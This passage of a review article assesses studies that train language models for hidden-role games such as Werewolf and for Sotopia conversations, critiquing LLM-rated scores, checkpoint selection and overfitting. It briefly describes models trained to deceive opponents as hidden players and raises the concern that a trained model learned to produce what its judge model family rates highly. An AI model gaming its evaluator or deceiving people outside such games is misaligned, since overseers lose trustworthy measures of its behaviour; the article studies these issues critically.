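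The paper is inconsistent about who gave these scores. It says that invited human participants gave all 178 ratings, with informed consent. But it also describes a "scalable evaluator" and an "evaluator model family", and it repeats the analysis without games against Qwen3.7-Plus because that opponent overlapped with the evaluator. These details imply that a language model, probably Qwen3.7-Plus, gave at least some of the ratings.

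People probably gave only 30 of the ratings, 15 for each version of the villagers. This estimate assumes that the model rated each game in the "scalable" part of the evaluation once, which would account for 148 ratings (74 matched pairs of games). The paper doesn't confirm this.

The results are therefore weak evidence about human opinion. Removing the Qwen3.7-Plus games left the gain in overall value at 1.09 points, so bias involving that opponent doesn't explain the gain, but the ratings still came from a model. Evaluators also knew how each game ended, so a successful vote may have looked wiser to them in hindsight, even though they were told not to reward winning by itself.

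### Opponents from outside training

Lingzhe Zhang and colleagues also tested their trained villagers against nine different Werewolf models, with 100 games each. The trained model controlled every villager. It won between 72% and 96% of games, and these four opponents show the range:

| Werewolf model | Village wins | F1 for identifying Werewolves | Werewolves voted out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 96% | 0.64 | 91% |
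| Qwen3.7-Max | 94% | 0.64 | 85% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 81% | 0.55 | 69% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 72% | 0.52 | 62% |

The villagers won only about 10% of their games at the start of training, so much of this success probably comes from training. The size of the improvement is unknown because the study doesn't report how the untrained villagers did against the same nine opponents. Seven of the nine are also Qwen models, but the hardest opponent, Kimi, is not.

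The villagers could win without knowing who all the Werewolves were. An F1 of 0.52 is about what a villager would get for naming one of the three Werewolves and nobody else. The village must remove all three Werewolves to win, so winning 72% of the games against Kimi means removing at least 72% of the Werewolves across all those games. Votes removed only 62%, so other actions, such as a Witch's poison, must have removed the rest.

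He and colleagues provide the missing comparison. They tested Qwen3-4B before and after training against Qwen3.8-27B, which had not appeared in the training games. These win rates combine the three trained games and three new ones:

| Side and opponent | Untrained | After imitation | After 180 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, against Gemma | 26.1% | 44.4% | 61.1% |
| Majority, against Qwen3.8 | 30.8% | 40.8% | 57.2% |
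| Hidden, against Gemma | 45.8% | 51.9% | 74.4% |
| Hidden, against Qwen3.8 | 26.7% | 37.5% | 37.5% |

Reinforcement learning helped the majority side almost equally against both opponents. It helped the hidden side by 22 points against Gemma, the training opponent, but not at all against Qwen3.8. Each figure comes from 360 games, which is enough to detect a gain near 22 points, though a small change against Qwen3.8 could have been missed. Imitation helped the hidden side against both opponents.

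A likely reason is that trained villagers can win by sharing what they know and voting together with their teammates, which are copies of the same model. A hidden player instead has to change what its opponents believe, and a false accusation that convinces Gemma may not convince Qwen3.8. He and colleagues suggest training against a wider range of opponents.

This explanation also limits what the majority result shows, because only the opponent was new. A trained villager might do worse if its teammates were people or other models that don't follow its lead. Xu and colleagues' human games test this better, because six of the seven players were people.

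Parts of the older systems also work with unfamiliar language models. Xu and colleagues trained their network on options proposed by GPT-3.5-turbo, then let it choose among options from other models. The network raised GPT-4's win rate from 23% to 35%, LLaMA-7B's from 14% to 19% and ChatGLM-6B's from 11% to 21%. Zheng Zhang and colleagues found that their rewriter also improved speeches drafted by GPT-5 and Qwen3-14B, though it had not been trained on examples written by either model.

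### Small changes to the rules

Changing one role or the number of players is an easier test than a new game. The network that Xu and colleagues trained on seven-player Werewolf raised the win rate from 18% to 23% with six players and from 27% to 30% with eight. Both gains are within the reported error ranges.

Ye and colleagues replaced the Guard with a Hunter, who may shoot another player when eliminated. They call the Hunter a new role, and their KTO stage used only games with a Guard. But the model's imitation data had already included 134 nine-player games with a Hunter.

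In a tournament under the new rules, the KTO-trained model won 56.3% of its games on average, compared with 56.0% for GPT-4o and 50.7% for the imitation-trained model of the same size. In direct play, GPT-4o beat the KTO-trained model 54% to 46%, although the KTO-trained model had won 65% of their games when the roles included a Guard. Some of what it learned therefore seems to have been specific to the original roles.

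### Held-out games

In the most demanding test of transfer, He and colleagues trained on Werewolf, Undercover and Insider and tested on Spyfall, Resistance and Chameleon. Against Gemma, the untrained Qwen3-4B won 38.6% of the held-out games. Imitation hardly changed the win rate (39.7%), but 180 updates of outcome training raised it to 54.4%.

After 240 updates, the win rate on the held-out games had fallen to 44.7%, while the rate on the trained games had risen further, from 81.1% to 85.6%. This is *overfitting*, in which a model keeps improving on its training tasks by learning habits that don't help elsewhere.

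Other training runs were less successful from the start. The table gives the held-out win rates that He and colleagues report, beginning in each case from the same imitation-trained model at 39.7%:

| Single-seat training | 60 updates | 120 updates | 180 updates | 240 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main run | | | 54.4% | 44.7% |
| Second run of the same recipe | 51.4% | | 38.1% | |
| Average of ten lighter runs | 43.0% | 41.6% | 45.2% | 45.8% |

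The second run is the clearest evidence that good results on the trained games don't show whether a model has learned anything more general. At 180 updates it matched the main run on those games, but on the held-out games its win rate was 16 points lower and it had lost all of its earlier improvement.

The ten lighter runs all finished above 39.7%, scoring between 40.6% and 50.8%, so some transfer is real. Larger and smaller models also improved, though less than the model in the main run. On the held-out games, Qwen3-1.7B rose from 32.5% to 36.7% and Qwen3-32B from 48.3% to 55.6%.

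### How choosing a checkpoint flatters the result

A *checkpoint* is a copy of the model saved during training. He et al. chose the 180-update checkpoint because it did best on the held-out games, then reported its win rate on those same games. This makes the result look better than that of a typical run.

Using the better of each full run's reported checkpoints instead of the one at 180 updates raises the average win rate on held-out games by more than 6 points. At 180 updates, the two runs won 54.4% and 38.1% of these games, an average of 46.3%. The better checkpoints won 54.4% and 51.4%, an average of 52.9%.

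Some of this would happen even if training had no effect. A win rate from 360 games has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so the highest-scoring of four equally good checkpoints would, on average, exceed its true win rate by nearly 3 points.

The 46.3% average is also close to the 45.8% from the lighter runs, which He and colleagues evaluated at a fixed point. Outcome training therefore probably adds 6 or 7 points in a typical run, rather than the main run's 15. They acknowledge the problem and recommend choosing the checkpoint on a separate set of games, which would mean adding new ones because only three were held out.

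### What broke between 180 and 240 updates

The model's performance fell most in two hidden roles. Its wins as the Spies in Resistance fell from 52 in 60 games to 27, and its wins as the Chameleon fell from 58 to 40. That is 43 fewer wins in these two roles, but total wins across all held-out games fell by only about 35, so the model did slightly better in its other roles combined.

Spies in Resistance win by making missions fail. After 180 training updates, the model played a fail card 98% of the time as a spy. After 240 updates, it did so only 60% of the time, close to the imitation-trained model's 64%. None of the games used in training has a similar decision, so further training could weaken this habit without reducing the reward.

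A caught Chameleon can still win by naming the secret word. Caught Chameleons did so 92% of the time at 180 updates but only 37% at 240. In one game, the earlier version correctly guessed "rabbit". In the same deal, the later version talked about needing to eat some cheese and then guessed "moo", the clue it had given.

The model also got worse at following the format of held-out games. The share of its actions in these games that were malformed rose from 0.6% after imitation to 5.9% at 180 updates and 8.7% at 240, compared with 1.7% in the trained games.

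### Did single-seat training transfer better?

He et al. conclude that single-seat training generalizes best. Their single-seat model reached a 54.4% win rate on the held-out games, while a model that controlled its whole team stayed near 47%. The self-play model won 42.8% after 40 updates, before its training collapsed.

There is a good reason to expect this, since frozen teammates make private conventions harder to develop.

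But the evidence is much weaker once the other runs are included. The whole-team model won 47%, slightly above the 46.3% average of the two full single-seat runs. At 120 updates, it won 46.7%, while the ten lighter single-seat runs ranged from 36.9% to 47.2%. The comparison that favours single-seat training is statistically significant, but the test accounts only for chance within the games, not for differences between training runs. Settling the question would take several whole-team runs, and the repeated collapse of self-play is better evidence than this comparison.

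### Elo ratings over 17 games

He and colleagues also entered their models in a tournament of 17 competitive games against nine other models and gave each model an Elo rating.

| Model | Untrained | After imitation | After outcome training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 922 | 976 | 1056 |
| Qwen3-4B | 953 | 1017 | 1060 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1008 | 1052 | 1091 |

The two smaller models ended about level with GPT-4o, which is rated 1066. GPT-5-mini is rated 1122. On the usual Elo scale, the 4B model's 42-point gain from outcome training would give it an expected score of about 56% against its earlier version, and the smallest model's 80-point gain would give it 61%.

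Three of the 17 games were used in training, so these ratings show less transfer than the number of games suggests. Most of the improvement came from hidden-role games, where the smallest, middle and largest models gained 122, 71 and 62 points respectively. The smallest and largest models also improved at bargaining. None of the models changed significantly in the bluffing games, the social-strategy games or the simple games in which players choose moves from a payoff table.

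### Conversations in Sotopia

Sotopia tests conversation outside hidden-role games. Two characters receive private goals, such as a high price for a seller and a low one for a buyer, and a language model scores the conversation on seven scales. Two studies of hidden-role games also report results in Sotopia, but both trained their models on Sotopia conversations first, so the results show that the methods work in Sotopia but do not show whether practice at Werewolf improves ordinary conversation.

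Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B by self-play on about 3,200 Sotopia conversations, with a reward based on GPT-5's scores. They then tested it in 100 conversations with the untrained model. The trained model scored higher than both the untrained model and a version trained with an earlier method that rewards single utterances. The largest gains were on skills that the reward didn't measure directly, especially seeking compromise.

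Jiang and colleagues present this as social intelligence that emerges without human supervision. However, a GPT-5 model also judged the test conversations, so Qwen may have learned in training to produce what that family of models rates highly. Some of the scores also credit what characters say regardless of what they do later. One measure gives credit for promises that help to reach an agreement, as when a character who wants fried chicken tonight promises to go to a salad bar tomorrow. The conversation ends before the character can keep or break the promise.

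Zheng Zhang and colleagues trained a separate version of their rewriter on 3,000 Sotopia turns. They attached it to two existing agents and measured how well each achieved its goal, on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Agent | All 450 tasks | 90 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 8.43 → 8.58 | 7.06 → 7.12 |
| MetaMind | 8.70 → 8.92 | 7.16 → 7.59 |

The gains are small except for MetaMind on the hard tasks, and the study gives no error ranges. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which also wrote the agents' original speeches.

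He and colleagues applied Sotopia's scales to the hidden-role games. Outcome training raised the goal score by 0.4 to 0.8 points across the three model sizes but lowered believability by 0.8 to 1.6 points. The judges mainly objected to copied speeches. They mentioned copying for 28% of the 4B model's players after imitation and 63% after 120 updates, while believability fell from 6.5 to 5.5. By 240 updates, mentions of copying had fallen to 29% and believability had returned to 6.5, but the model was losing more of the held-out games.
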